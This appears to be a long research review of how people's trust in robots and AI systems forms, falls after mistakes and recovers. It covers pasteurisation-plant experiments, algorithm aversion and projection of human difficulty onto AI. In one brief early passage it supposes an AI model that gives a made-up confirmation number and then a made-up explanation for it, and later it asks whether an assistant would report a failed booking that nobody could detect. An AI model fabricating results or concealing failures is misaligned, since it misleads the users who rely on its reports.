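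Ratings of reliability and capability rose and fell together, as did ratings of sincerity and ethics. This supports a distinction between performance and moral trust, but not a finer one. The distinction was imperfect, because evidence about one kind of trust also affected ratings of the other, and Ullman and Malle call the similarity between the two notable. Part of the overlap is reasonable. A security officer that disregards procedures is both behaving badly and doing its job badly, so a reader has grounds to lower both ratings.

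Kim and colleagues showed 200 business students a videotaped interview with an accountant applying for a job. A former employer had accused the applicant of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. The researchers varied only the reason for the act. Some students heard that the applicant had not known the tax rules, which is a failure of competence. Others heard that the applicant had understated the income on purpose, which is a failure of integrity.

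In a pilot study with 71 other students, each accusation lowered ratings of both competence and integrity. The researchers suspect that students who heard only the accusation wondered what else might be wrong. So people can distinguish competence from character and still treat a failure in one as evidence about the other.

The accountant knows whether the error was deliberate, and investigators might find an email that proves it. But an AI assistant that gave a made-up confirmation number may also give a made-up explanation for it.

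### Apologies, denials and corrections

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, the applicant then either apologised and promised that it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics. Apologising generally worked better after an accusation of incompetence, and denial worked better after an accusation of dishonesty. This fits Reeder and Brewer's rules. An applicant who apologises admits the offence but also promises to improve, and people believe that someone who once performed badly can perform well. Admitting a deliberate fraud, however, confirms a dishonesty that later good behaviour will hardly disprove.

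The match between reply and accusation accounted for about 19% of the variation in integrity ratings but only about 4% of the variation in willingness to hire, and it had no significant effect on competence ratings. In a second experiment, students also saw evidence of the applicant's guilt or innocence. Denial worked better when the evidence showed innocence, and apology worked better when it showed guilt, since a guilty person who denies the offence has also lied.

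*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews research on trust repair, reports that robots regained more trust by apologising and blaming themselves than by denying a failure, and that denial sometimes did worse than saying nothing. If a robot makes a promise and then breaks it, trust drops further. Any verbal repair also becomes less effective with repetition. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore trustworthiness after three violations.

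Experiments with robots also suggest that ratings of competence and ratings of other qualities recover differently after a failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot delivered materials successfully and then failed. Its rating for "meets task needs" fell from 86 to 41. After the robot responded with facial expressions and speech, ratings of its autonomy returned to their earlier level, but ratings of its competence, which had been in the 70s before the failure, recovered only to the low 60s. This partial recovery seems sensible, because an expression of regret gives people no evidence that the next delivery will succeed.

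*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) found instead that after a small robot violated people's trust, their moral trust fell significantly but their performance trust did not. However, technical problems left usable data from only 14 participants, and the change in performance trust was fairly close to significant (p = 0.07), so the experiment gives little reason to think that the two kinds of trust responded differently.

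Explanations may help when a robot refuses to do something. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people who heard an explanation for a refusal showed no significant loss of trust afterwards, though their average trust was lower overall. The experiment used a simple game and followed participants only briefly, so it is unclear whether the other group would have regained trust as the robot kept cooperating.

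After a failure of competence, the best way to regain trust may be to find and fix the mistake. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) draws this conclusion from earlier research and applies it to social chatbots. A chatbot that notices its own mistranslation shows a skill that will be useful in later translations, which it doesn't show if somebody else finds the mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an adviser's errors lowered trust in the adviser, and neither proactive nor reactive intervention by an AI assistant significantly reduced this loss of trust.

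A chatbot's apology is also weaker evidence of future improvement than a person's. A colleague who apologises for misreading "table" will probably remember the word. Many chatbots do not learn permanently from a conversation, so the same model may make the same mistake for the next user right after promising not to. The promise is evidence of improvement only if the assistant saves a note about the word or its maker changes the model. Users who treat the apology as a sign of good character may therefore regain trust without reason to expect better translations.

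### What it means to call a robot honest

A person who rates a robot as "honest" may mean that its statements are usually true, or that it would admit a mistake nobody had noticed. They may also be speaking figuratively, as people do when they call kitchen scales honest. The rating is the same in each case, but only the second meaning clearly goes beyond what the robot has already done.

In *Can you trust your trust measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) let people answer that a question did not apply. Many did, particularly for questions about social qualities. After reading about a non-humanoid robot in a fire evacuation, some participants answered that "This robot is principled" did not apply to robots in general. The frequency of such answers changed when the researchers instead described a humanoid robot playing a game, even though a statement about robots in general should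 not depend on the robot in the example. People do not seem to have a settled view of which traits a machine can have.

Average trust scores did not differ significantly between people who had this option and people who did not. The scores are therefore fairly stable, but an average alone doesn't show how many participants considered the question meaningless. The experiment with Pepper's speeches has this problem, because participants had to say what the robot truly believed and could not answer that it believed nothing. Malle and Ullman's questionnaire helps by including a "Does Not Fit" option. The evidence for the questionnaire is harder to assess, because reviewers for HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) found no tests of reliability or validity in the paper on the newer version. Much of that testing is in Ullman's dissertation.

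Researchers can learn more by asking for predictions. They could ask people who have rated an assistant's honesty whether it would report a failed booking if the traveller had no way of finding out, and how much they would bet on their answer. If people who give higher ratings also bet more on the assistant reporting the failure, the ratings reflect expectations about how it would behave in situations its record doesn't cover. If the ratings and bets are unrelated, "honest" probably reflects only approval of its thirty accurate letters.

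## Does trust begin with actions and move on to the agent?

A few insults were enough for people to rate the robot Pepper as unsociable. In an influential 1985 theory about couples, the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed that trust forms more slowly, and that people learn to predict what a partner does before they come to trust the partner. Researchers later applied the theory to machines. If it is right, a new user of a translation assistant should first expect good translations and only gradually come to trust the assistant itself.

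### From predictability to faith

On this theory, trust starts with predictability. Someone whose new partner has phoned every evening expects a call tonight. With more experience, trust is based on dependability, because the calls begin to suggest a reliable character. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes this as trust in the person rather than in specific actions. Eventually people have faith that the partner will be caring in situations that have never arisen, such as a serious illness. Faith builds on predictability and dependability but goes beyond the evidence for them.

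Bonnie Muir applied these stages to machines in 1987 and 1994. In her version, predictability concerns acts, dependability concerns dispositions and faith concerns motives. An operator first finds that a pump behaves predictably, then decides that it is dependable by nature, and finally expects it to remain so. The step from predictability to dependability is therefore a step from trusting an action to trusting the agent.

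Lee and See cite some evidence of a similar sequence in workplaces, from Zuboff's research on operators adapting to new technology. The operators' trust depended first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology worked, and finally on a leap of faith. But understanding a complicated machine takes longer than watching it succeed a few times, so this order could arise even if the operators never formed a view of the machine's character.

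### The pasteurisation experiments

To study how trust changes, researchers needed a machine that people could operate for hours and that would fail when the researchers wanted it to. Muir and Neville Moray used a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. John Lee and Moray later used the same kind of simulation but published first, in 1992.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the 1992 experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants ran a plant with two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump failed to respond accurately on trial 26 and again on trial 40. The first fault lasted one trial, and the second affected every trial that day. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped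 sharply when it failed. According to Jieun Lee, trust began to recover even while a fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level.

John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reports four experiments with the plant. Brief and lasting faults both affected trust over several trials. Lee also asked operators how confident they were in their own manual control, a subject that he and Moray took up in a 1994 paper. Operators' choices between automatic and manual control corresponded to their trust and self-confidence together. Operators also monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

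### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings from 1992. Raeth and Reising (1998), who adapted it for fighter pilots in _Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation_, give its coefficients. With the products multiplied out, it is

Trust(t) = 0.570 Trust(t−1) − 0.740 Fault(t) + 0.296 Fault(t−1) + 0.062 Performance(t) − 0.013 Performance(t−1)

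The current trial is t, and t−1 is the one before. Trust runs from 1 to 10. Performance is what the operator and the automation achieve together, as a percentage of the best possible result. A fault makes the pump's output differ from what the operator set. Lee and Moray coded faults averaging 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a trial without a fault as 0. The full equation also has a term for random variation.

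Suppose performance has been steady at 70% and trust has settled at 7.97, the value the equation then gives on every trial. On trial 26, a pump has a fault of the largest size and performance falls to 50%. On trial 27, the fault is gone and performance is back at 70%.

| Trial | Fault | Performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 70% | 7.97 |
| 26 | 4 | 50% | 3.77 |
| 27 | 0 | 70% | 7.02 |
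| 28 | 0 | 70% | 7.43 |
| 29 | 0 | 70% | 7.67 |
| 30 | 0 | 70% | 7.80 |

Trust falls by 4.20 points on trial 26. The fault accounts for 2.96 of those points (0.740 × 4), and the lost output for the other 1.24 (0.062 × 20). Trust would have dropped to about 5 even if the plant's output had not fallen. Most of the recovery comes on the next trial, and the remaining gap shrinks by 43% on each later trial.

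If the fault continues and performance stays at 70%, the equation predicts that trust will fall further, towards 3.84. In the equation, trust can recover during a lasting fault only if performance improves, which might happen if the operator learns to compensate for the bad pump. Trust would then rise even though the pump was just as faulty, because the measure of performance includes the operator's own work.

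A 2021 experiment by Yang and colleagues shows more directly that trust in a machine can depend on results the machine did not fully control. The 75 participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, they chose a picture, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the participant's final choice was also wrong than when it was right.

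The aid's correct recommendations raised trust more when participants had first chosen the wrong picture. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a contrast effect, a bias in which one stimulus distorts the judgment of another. The larger rise in trust may also be reasonable, because a choice that participants got wrong was probably hard, so the aid's success on it was better evidence of its ability.

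### How the equation treats a long record

Someone who has come to see a pump as dependable should be less troubled by a single fault. The Beta-binomial model gives this result without assuming that trust develops in stages. If a user starts from Beta(2,2) and sees five successes, a failure then lowers the expected success rate from 78% to 70%. After 25 successes, a failure lowers it only from 93% to 90%. In Lee and Moray's equation, however, a fault of the largest size lowers trust by 2.96 points no matter how long the pump has worked.

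This is not strong evidence that operators ignored the pump's record, because they saw only two episodes of failure, too few to show whether a longer record would have protected trust. Raeth and Reising report that adding information from two trials back did not improve the equation's fit, but the equation already includes the previous trust rating, which reflects some of the past. It has no separate term for a disposition, so the lag in trust could come from a lasting view of the pump or from a forecast that operators were slow to revise.

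Later models describe changes in trust differently. Yang and colleagues mention one in which trust at each moment follows a Beta distribution, and report that it predicts trust better than existing models. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a model that switches between several linear equations, so that good and bad performance can have unequal effects, whereas in Lee and Moray's equation a rise in performance adds as much trust as an equal fall removes. The 2025 model's coefficients also differ from person to person.

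The 60% to 86% of variance that Lee and See report comes from a different equation, which predicts how much operators used the automatic controllers. According to John Lee's dissertation, that equation combined trust with self-confidence and each operator's bias. In a further experiment, the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation. The good fit therefore reflects the operators' own dispositions as well as their views of the plant.

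### Faith at the beginning

Muir and Moray tested the stages in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance. This agrees with Lee and Moray's equation, in which a fault lowers trust even without a loss of output. With a few exceptions, though, trust changed very little with experience, which is surprising if experience is supposed to move people from one stage to the next.

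To find the order of the stages, Muir and Moray checked which of the three ratings best predicted overall trust at each point. The best predictor was faith at the beginning, then dependability, and finally predictability, although they had expected predictability to come first.

Lee and See say the reversal occurs because operators, unlike most couples, can learn about purpose before they see any behaviour. Jieun Lee describes an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which drivers whose introduction to an automated car encouraged them to trust it paid less attention while using it than drivers whose introduction did not.

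A simpler explanation is that new operators have little basis for judging whether a pump is predictable. They can still have a general expectation that it will work, and they may report this when asked about their faith in it. The expectation may come from assuming that researchers would not ask them to run a plant that didn't work, rather than from a belief about the pump's character.

The reversed order has also been hard to reproduce. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) calls the original work seminal but notes that a recent attempt to replicate it had failed. In the full replication in Jieun Lee's thesis, 12 male students in Japan operated a reprogrammed version of the plant. Dependability best predicted their trust, both at the start and later. In a partial replication with engineering students, dependability also came first and remained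 the best predictor at most points. Faith became the best predictor when these students understood how all the plant's subsystems worked. That is closer to the original theory, in which faith comes after other kinds of trust, than to Muir and Moray's result.

Lee suggests that people have changed since the 1980s, and found that participants in the newer experiments used automatic control more. The small samples explain the different results at least as well. With 12 people, an observed correlation of 0.80 between a rating and overall trust is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.42 and 0.94. If predictability, dependability and faith all correlate strongly with trust, chance could easily determine which has the highest observed correlation.

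Inferring stages from the best predictor of trust is also a problem, because a rating can predict differences in trust between people only if they differ on that rating. If all the operators thought a pump was perfectly predictable, predictability would explain none of the differences in their trust, even if it was why they all trusted the pump. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to follow individual operators and see whether each came to expect particular actions before forming a view of the machine.

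### What a questionnaire can separate

If dependability matters from the start, people may trust the agent almost immediately. But this depends on what participants mean by "dependable." If they mean that they can count on the machine to do its job, many people would call that trust or something close to it, so ratings of dependability and trust would correlate strongly whatever the trust was based on. Participants could also rate the pump's dependability by estimating its success rate, without attributing a lasting nature to it.

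Dependability in Muir's definition, as Jieun Lee summarises it, concerns the capability of the entire machine rather than its specific components. This adds to the difficulty because it combines two dimensions that Lee and See keep separate, level of detail and attributional abstraction.

Lee and See do not always put a term in the same category either. They list predictability as part of performance, but when they classify the bases of trust in earlier research, they put Jennings's 1967 use of it under process. Questionnaires that use the same word may therefore measure different things.

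The instructions given to participants can blur the distinction further. Lee and Moray (1992) told participants that they would assess the plant's performance by its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. This wording presented faith as a way of judging performance. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), who quote the instructions in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, suspect that they encouraged participants to tie their trust to performance and disregard outside causes.

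Researchers can also vary what a machine does separately from how it works. Dekarske and colleagues asked 80 people to count odd circles hidden in a grid, with help from an automated searcher. The searcher reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the odd circles it found. It moved row by row, at random, or directly from one odd circle to the next, a path that looked much like random movement. After each trial, participants rated how familiar they were with its strategy, how reliable it was and how much they trusted it.

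In an earlier analysis, the researchers found that people trusted the searcher more when it was more capable and when its strategy was easier to follow. This suggests that people consider both how a machine works and how well it performs. But the strategies also affected performance, since a searcher that goes straight to each odd circle finds more of them than one that wanders. A cleaner test would compare two searchers that find the same circles by different routes.

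### Drivers and railway signallers

Jieun Lee studied trust in automated driving rather than in a pasteurisation plant. In a simulator experiment, drivers received either detailed or limited information about a partly automated car, which then failed because it had reached the limits of its design or because it malfunctioned. Dependability again best captured the drivers' initial trust. After the failure, drivers seemed to care more about whether it involved a critical risk than about its type, although Lee had expected trust to recover after a failure caused by the car's limits but not after a malfunction.

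Trust in automated cars can recover well after a failure. Lee describes an experiment by Kraus and colleagues (2019) in which a car occasionally asked the driver to take over because of a system failure. Trust dropped just after a request but continued to rise as the car drove without errors. In Lee and Moray's plant, trust did not fully recover. One possible reason is that a request to take over warns the driver, whereas the faulty pump delivered the wrong amount without warning.

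Participants in most simulator experiments are new to the machine and use it for a few hours or days, which leaves little time for the basis of their trust to change gradually. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) instead studied experienced railway signallers in Britain who worked with Automatic Route Setting, a system that sets train routes from the timetable and decides which late trains should go first. They observed the signallers for 90 minutes at four signalling centres and asked them about nine aspects of trust, including reliability, competence, understandability and faith.

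In laboratory experiments, reliability and competence usually matter most, but among the signallers, understanding of the automation was the strongest dimension of trust. Some aspects of trust also differed significantly with how often signallers intervened and with how much time they spent on things other than signalling.

This result fits the idea that experienced users trust a machine because of how it works, but the signallers may not have developed that trust in stages. A safety-critical railway system has to be very reliable, so signallers probably agree about its reliability and differ more in how well they understand it. Understanding could then be more strongly related to trust than reliability is, even if all of them had trusted the system for the same reason since their first week.

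Understanding the system is also particularly useful in this job because the system does not show which route it will set next. Signallers rarely turn it off. If they expect it to choose badly, they set a route first or disable it on one section of track. A signaller who knows how the system ranks late trains can predict what it will do in a disruption that has never happened before, much as an engineer who has studied a pump controller's design can predict what the controller will do.

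## Which mistakes change people's view of the whole system?

Signallers who know how their route-setting system ranks late trains can work around its bad choices. Operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant could also work around a faulty pump if its fault was regular. According to Lee and See, experiments by Muir and Moray showed that a small fault with unpredictable results could reduce trust more than a large but constant one.

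Suppose one pump always delivers 20% less milk than the operator asks for. The operator can ask for 25% more and get the right amount. A second pump delivers anything from 5% too little to 5% too much, and no setting corrects that. The first pump has the larger fault, but the operator can think it a poor pump and still trust it to deliver four fifths of any amount requested. The second pump is less predictable, so it is reasonable to trust it less. Lee and See also cite research by Riley in which people relied on faulty automation if they already knew about the fault.

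AI assistants can have predictable or unpredictable faults. An assistant that always writes dates in the American order is a nuisance, but the user soon learns to swap the day and the month. If an assistant occasionally leaves out the word "not", the user has to check every sentence, even though it may make fewer mistakes.

Lee and See add that trust in an automated system tends to reflect its worst behaviour. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that failures of an aid for diagnosing faults affected trust more than its correct recommendations did. Some of this imbalance is justified, as the Beta-binomial model shows. Whether the worst behaviour deserves the most attention also depends on how much harm it does. Someone who wants a summary of the news can judge an assistant by its average performance, but a business that uses it to translate contracts has to worry about one bad translation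 losing a customer.

The timing of mistakes also matters. In research by Fox and Boehm-Davis that Lee and See review, automation that was unreliable at first earned less trust even after it improved, while trust held up better if the automation started well and then declined. A user who only counted successes and failures would reach the same opinion in either order. This suggests that people form a view of the machine early and use it to interpret later results, although people who distrust a machine may also stop using it and miss the improvement.

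### Mistakes on easy tasks

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that an automated aid's mistakes on easy trials did more to undermine trust than its mistakes on difficult ones. They ran two experiments in which people searched for targets with the aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made mistakes on difficult trials alone or on easy trials as well, and the researchers also varied whether it missed targets or raised false alarms. In *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, Candrian and Scherer (2023) review other research with the same result, and note that failures at simple tasks reduce trust more even when a system outperforms people overall.

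Errors on tasks that people find easy can reduce their trust in a system. TAS Library, an online collection of research on autonomous systems, summarises a 2014 paper by Madhavan about people who screen for targets with a new and relatively unproven system. Screeners were much less likely to trust the system if it made errors that they would not have made alone. Background information about the system led to better trust and use, even though the system had little track record.

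This reaction has two possible explanations. A screener may be judging the aid's general ability, thinking that an aid that misses an obvious knife will certainly miss a hidden one. That would justify ignoring the aid on every image. Or the screener may have learned only that the aid is no use on easy images, where people don't need help anyway, which would be a reason to ignore it on those images but keep using it on hard ones.

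People are also most likely to notice mistakes on tasks they find easy. A user who can't read Portuguese will spot a wrong date or a misspelt name in an AI assistant's translation, but not a legal term with the wrong meaning. Nearly all the mistakes this user knows about will therefore look foolish, regardless of the assistant's full record.

### Algorithm aversion

People can also turn against a machine whose mistakes aren't foolish. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) describe a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most drivers would shrug this off, but many would lose confidence in a satellite navigation device that gave the same bad advice. The paper uses the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use algorithms that forecast better than humans do. The researchers ran five studies to test whether seeing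 an algorithm make mistakes contributes to this reluctance.

In the first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They used application data to predict real students' percentile ranks among their classmates, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw how they had done, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on 10 more students, earning a dollar for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

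People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when 354 other people chose between the model and a stranger's predictions, so pride in one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. They also had people rank American states by number of airline passengers. Human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but in a study with 1,036 participants, seeing the model's predictions still made people less likely to choose it. In a smaller version with 410 participants, the effect was not significant among those who had seen the model do better.

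In the first study, confidence in the model differed more between groups than people's confidence in their own predictions did. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's predictions. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own, but this difference was not significant.

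People who had expected the model to do better were right to lose confidence in it. In the first study, its predictions were wrong by about 22 percentiles on average, and fewer than one in five came within 5 percentiles of the truth. Participants went wrong in comparing the model with themselves, because their own predictions were off by about 27 percentiles. People who had seen only the model's results could not have known this, but those who had seen both sets of results could have. Even so, they ended up about equally confident in the model and in themselves, and across the studies most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

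Participants were always choosing about more forecasts of the same kind. The studies therefore show that people lost trust in the model's forecasts about students or airline traffic, but not that they would have distrusted it with a different task.

### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

One explanation for algorithm aversion is the "perfect automation schema", the idea that people expect machines to work almost perfectly but expect other people to make mistakes. An error therefore contradicts their expectations of a machine but fits their expectations of a person. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which people who initially expected perfect automation stopped using it when it proved imperfect. Participants were also more likely to reject an automated aid than a human one, although they said they preferred automated aids.

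High expectations alone would not produce this reaction. Suppose a user expects both a person and a machine to succeed 95% of the time. The user's opinion of the person is equivalent to having seen 19 successes and 1 failure, so after one more failure, the user expects 19 successes in 21 attempts, or about 90%. But the user thinks the machine either works or is broken. There is a 90% chance that it works and never fails, and a 10% chance that it is broken and fails half the time, which also gives an expected success rate of 95%. A single failure proves that the machine is broken, and the expected rate drops to 50%.

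The schema is therefore best understood as a belief about what kind of thing a machine is. The belief fits a pocket calculator, which is broken if it gets a sum wrong. But a statistical model that predicts students' careers will make mistakes even when it is working normally, because nobody can predict careers precisely, and a chatbot will also make occasional mistakes.

Newer evidence suggests that people do not always hold this belief about AI. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (2023), Rieger, Kugler and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people did a simulated medical X-ray task with help from an agent that the researchers described as an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. The agent was perfect at first, then made mistakes, then was perfect again. Participants trusted the supposed expert more than the AI system, and the AI system more than the novice. Trust fell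 and recovered as usual, and people forgave all three agents to a similar degree. Rieger and colleagues conclude that people now have an "imperfect automation schema".

Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who had seen no forecasts, were also more confident in the machine than in an untrained person. But the experiments had different results after a mistake, perhaps partly because of what the machine was called. Dietvorst and colleagues called theirs a statistical model, while Rieger and colleagues called theirs AI.

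In three studies, Candrian and Scherer found that people responded more favourably to an error by a system described as "AI" than to an error by one described as "algorithmic". They explain this with attribution theory. Whatever caused an error is likely to cause it again if the system follows fixed rules, but may be temporary if the system learns. People therefore treat an algorithm's mistake as evidence about the algorithm as a whole, and are more willing to treat an AI system's mistake as a one-off. This leniency is justified for a program that retrains on its errors, but not for a chatbot that forgets each conversation, even if its maker calls it AI.

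### Judging AI by what people find difficult

Dreyfuss and Raux offer an account of why some mistakes matter more than others. They call it human projection, which means assuming that what is hard, easy or similar for people is so for an AI system. In their model, the difficulty that a user expects a task to have for the AI is

λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

where λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the degree of projection. Suppose 80% of people get a problem wrong, while an AI system has an 18% chance of getting it wrong. If difficulty is the chance of failure, a user with a λ of one half expects the system to fail 49% of the time, and one who projects fully expects 80%. The user then judges the system's ability as a teacher judges a pupil's, and treats failure at an apparently easy task as strong evidence of low ability.

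To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux used the 414 mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success had been unrelated to how hard the problems were for people. The problems were multiple-choice, came from an international test, and ranged from primary school to high school level. Adults recruited online solved 67% of them on average, fewer than ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

In one experiment, each participant tried ten of the problems. For each problem, 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved it, and 222 estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had. Accurate estimates earned a small bonus. The researchers didn't tell either group about the other, and they never mentioned difficulty.

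| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success of a random person | about 85% | about 30% |
| Predicted success of ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| Actual success of ChatGPT | about 80% | about 80% |

Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder, so they overestimated it on the easy ones and underestimated it on the hard ones. For each extra percentage point of people who got a problem wrong, estimates fell by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.67 points for a person. The smaller drop for ChatGPT may come mostly from a belief that machines are good at mathematics, rather than from people projecting difficulty onto AI only partly, because the most optimistic tenth of those who judged a person showed almost the same drop, 0.35 points.

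The researchers then showed participants one of ChatGPT's answers to another problem, which was either easy or hard for people, and told them whether it was correct. Participants used this to revise an earlier estimate for a difficult problem. The fitted effects imply that success on a hard problem raised estimates about 13 percentage points more than success on an easy one, while failure on an easy problem lowered them only about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. For estimates about a person, the gap between easy and hard failures was larger, at about 11 points.

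Task similarity, rather than ability, may explain part of the gap between hard and easy successes. Participants were predicting the result on a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem was also evidence from a similar task. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this is one reason difficulty had a larger effect for successes than for failures, since an easy failure is evidence from a less similar task.

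### All or nothing

Projection can also produce too much trust. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a firm which projects fully will not settle on giving AI only one of two kinds of work, even if that would be best. Once the firm sees AI beat its staff at the hard work, it concludes AI has more ability and so must beat them at the easy work too. If AI does worse than the staff, the firm concludes it has less ability and gives it no work.

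In the accompanying experiment, 117 people assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI system and saw whether their choice had solved each one. Half the problems were at grade-school level and half at high-school level. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI system solved 66% of each. Participants then decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to give the grade-school problems to humans and the high-school problems to AI.

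For half of the participants, the AI system was called Morgan, had a human-like logo, and showed its sample answers as if someone were typing them. The other half read about a "black box", described without any reference to a human being. With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the AI system both kinds of problem, compared with 15% with the black box. Fewer people chose the best plan with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

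The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI system, which alone could have made them give it less work, but the difference in over-adoption remained after Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for those expectations. Their explanation also fits better with participants' estimates of the AI's success after the 60 problems. People who thought Morgan good at one kind of problem, easy or hard, tended to think it good at the other, while estimates of the black box's success on the two kinds were unrelated.

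Results from an earlier sample of 309 people were more mixed. The black box again reduced over-adoption, but it did not lead more people to the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many participants had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, because the instructions had not mentioned school levels. Over-adoption also reduced the number of problems solved only slightly. On average, the best plan would solve 14.4 of the 20 final problems, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to AI and 10.1 for giving everything to humans.

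### Equally useless answers

People project other things besides difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a parenting website's chatbot that matches each question to a stock of prepared answers that people have checked. Dewey's answers are nearly always sound, but sometimes they answer a different question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back doesn't help, but a person might have misunderstood the question that way. Advice on the best baby food is just as unhelpful, and it is a much stranger mistake.

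The researchers collected real exchanges and asked parents to rate how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person was to misunderstand the question in the same way. They chose five pairs of answers that were equally useless but differed in how reasonable the misunderstanding seemed. In the main experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents read three helpful exchanges followed by two useless ones. The useless answers showed reasonable misunderstandings for 451 participants and unreasonable ones for the other 454.

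Trust in the chatbot fell 75% more after unreasonable mistakes than after reasonable ones, and estimates of its accuracy fell 80% more. When participants could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used the chatbot. The difference is statistically significant, but so few people used it that the choice of link is stronger evidence.

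If a human adviser answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food, the adviser would seem confused or inattentive, and a parent might well ignore the rest of the advice. Dewey's strange answers do not show inattention, because Dewey measures the similarity of texts in its own way, and most of its answers were very useful. Strange mistakes even have an advantage, because a parent will notice at once that an answer is about baby food, while an answer that almost fits the question could mislead.

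### When is a strong reaction to an easy mistake justified?

A mistake on an easy task should strongly affect people's view of a machine if the machine finds the same things difficult as people do. In the earlier example, an able agent failed 2% of easy tasks and a weak one failed 20%, so a single easy failure raised the probability that the agent was weak from 50% to 91%. If human difficulty makes no difference to a machine, its failure rate is the same on easy and hard tasks. Suppose this rate is 26% for an able machine and 55% for a weak one, which are the overall failure rates of the two agents if half their tasks are easy. One failure then raises the probability that the machine is weak from 50% to only 68%, even if people find the task easy, so a user who concludes 91% has overreacted.

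Most users don't know which kind of machine they have. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the machine finds the same tasks hard as people do, and that in either case it is equally likely to be able or weak. After the machine fails one easy task, the probability that it is weak is (20 + 55) / (2 + 20 + 26 + 55), or 73%. The probability that its difficulties don't match people's rises from 50% to 79%, because machines of that kind fail easy tasks much more often. An easy mistake should therefore make the user doubt both the machine's ability and the assumption that tasks easy for people are easy for the machine.

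Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational. A user who knows little about how an AI system works needs some basis for predicting what it can do, and human performance is a familiar one. Someone who learned about each task separately would avoid false generalisations but would learn much more slowly. The same shortcut can mislead people about one another. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of listeners who hear a foreigner make a basic grammatical mistake and conclude that the speaker is poorly educated, as they might with a native speaker.

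Projection seems to predict people's choices better than AI's. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports experiments in which participants made choices and then predicted the choices of either generative AI or other people. They projected their own choices onto AI about as much as onto people, but their average predictions about people were substantially more accurate.

It is unclear how far projection misleads users of today's systems. There appears to be no published replication of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments with a current model, and GPT-3.5 is now very old. Current models can solve far harder mathematics, so a replication would need tasks that they still fail reasonably often. Dreyfuss and Raux cite other research from 2023 and 2024 in which AI systems struggled with tasks that people found simple, and Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that people's predictions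 could be especially inaccurate for larger models. But if foolish mistakes make up a smaller share of newer models' mistakes, then the tasks that are hard for these models are now closer to the tasks that are hard for people, and a foolish mistake is better evidence than it used to be that something is wrong.

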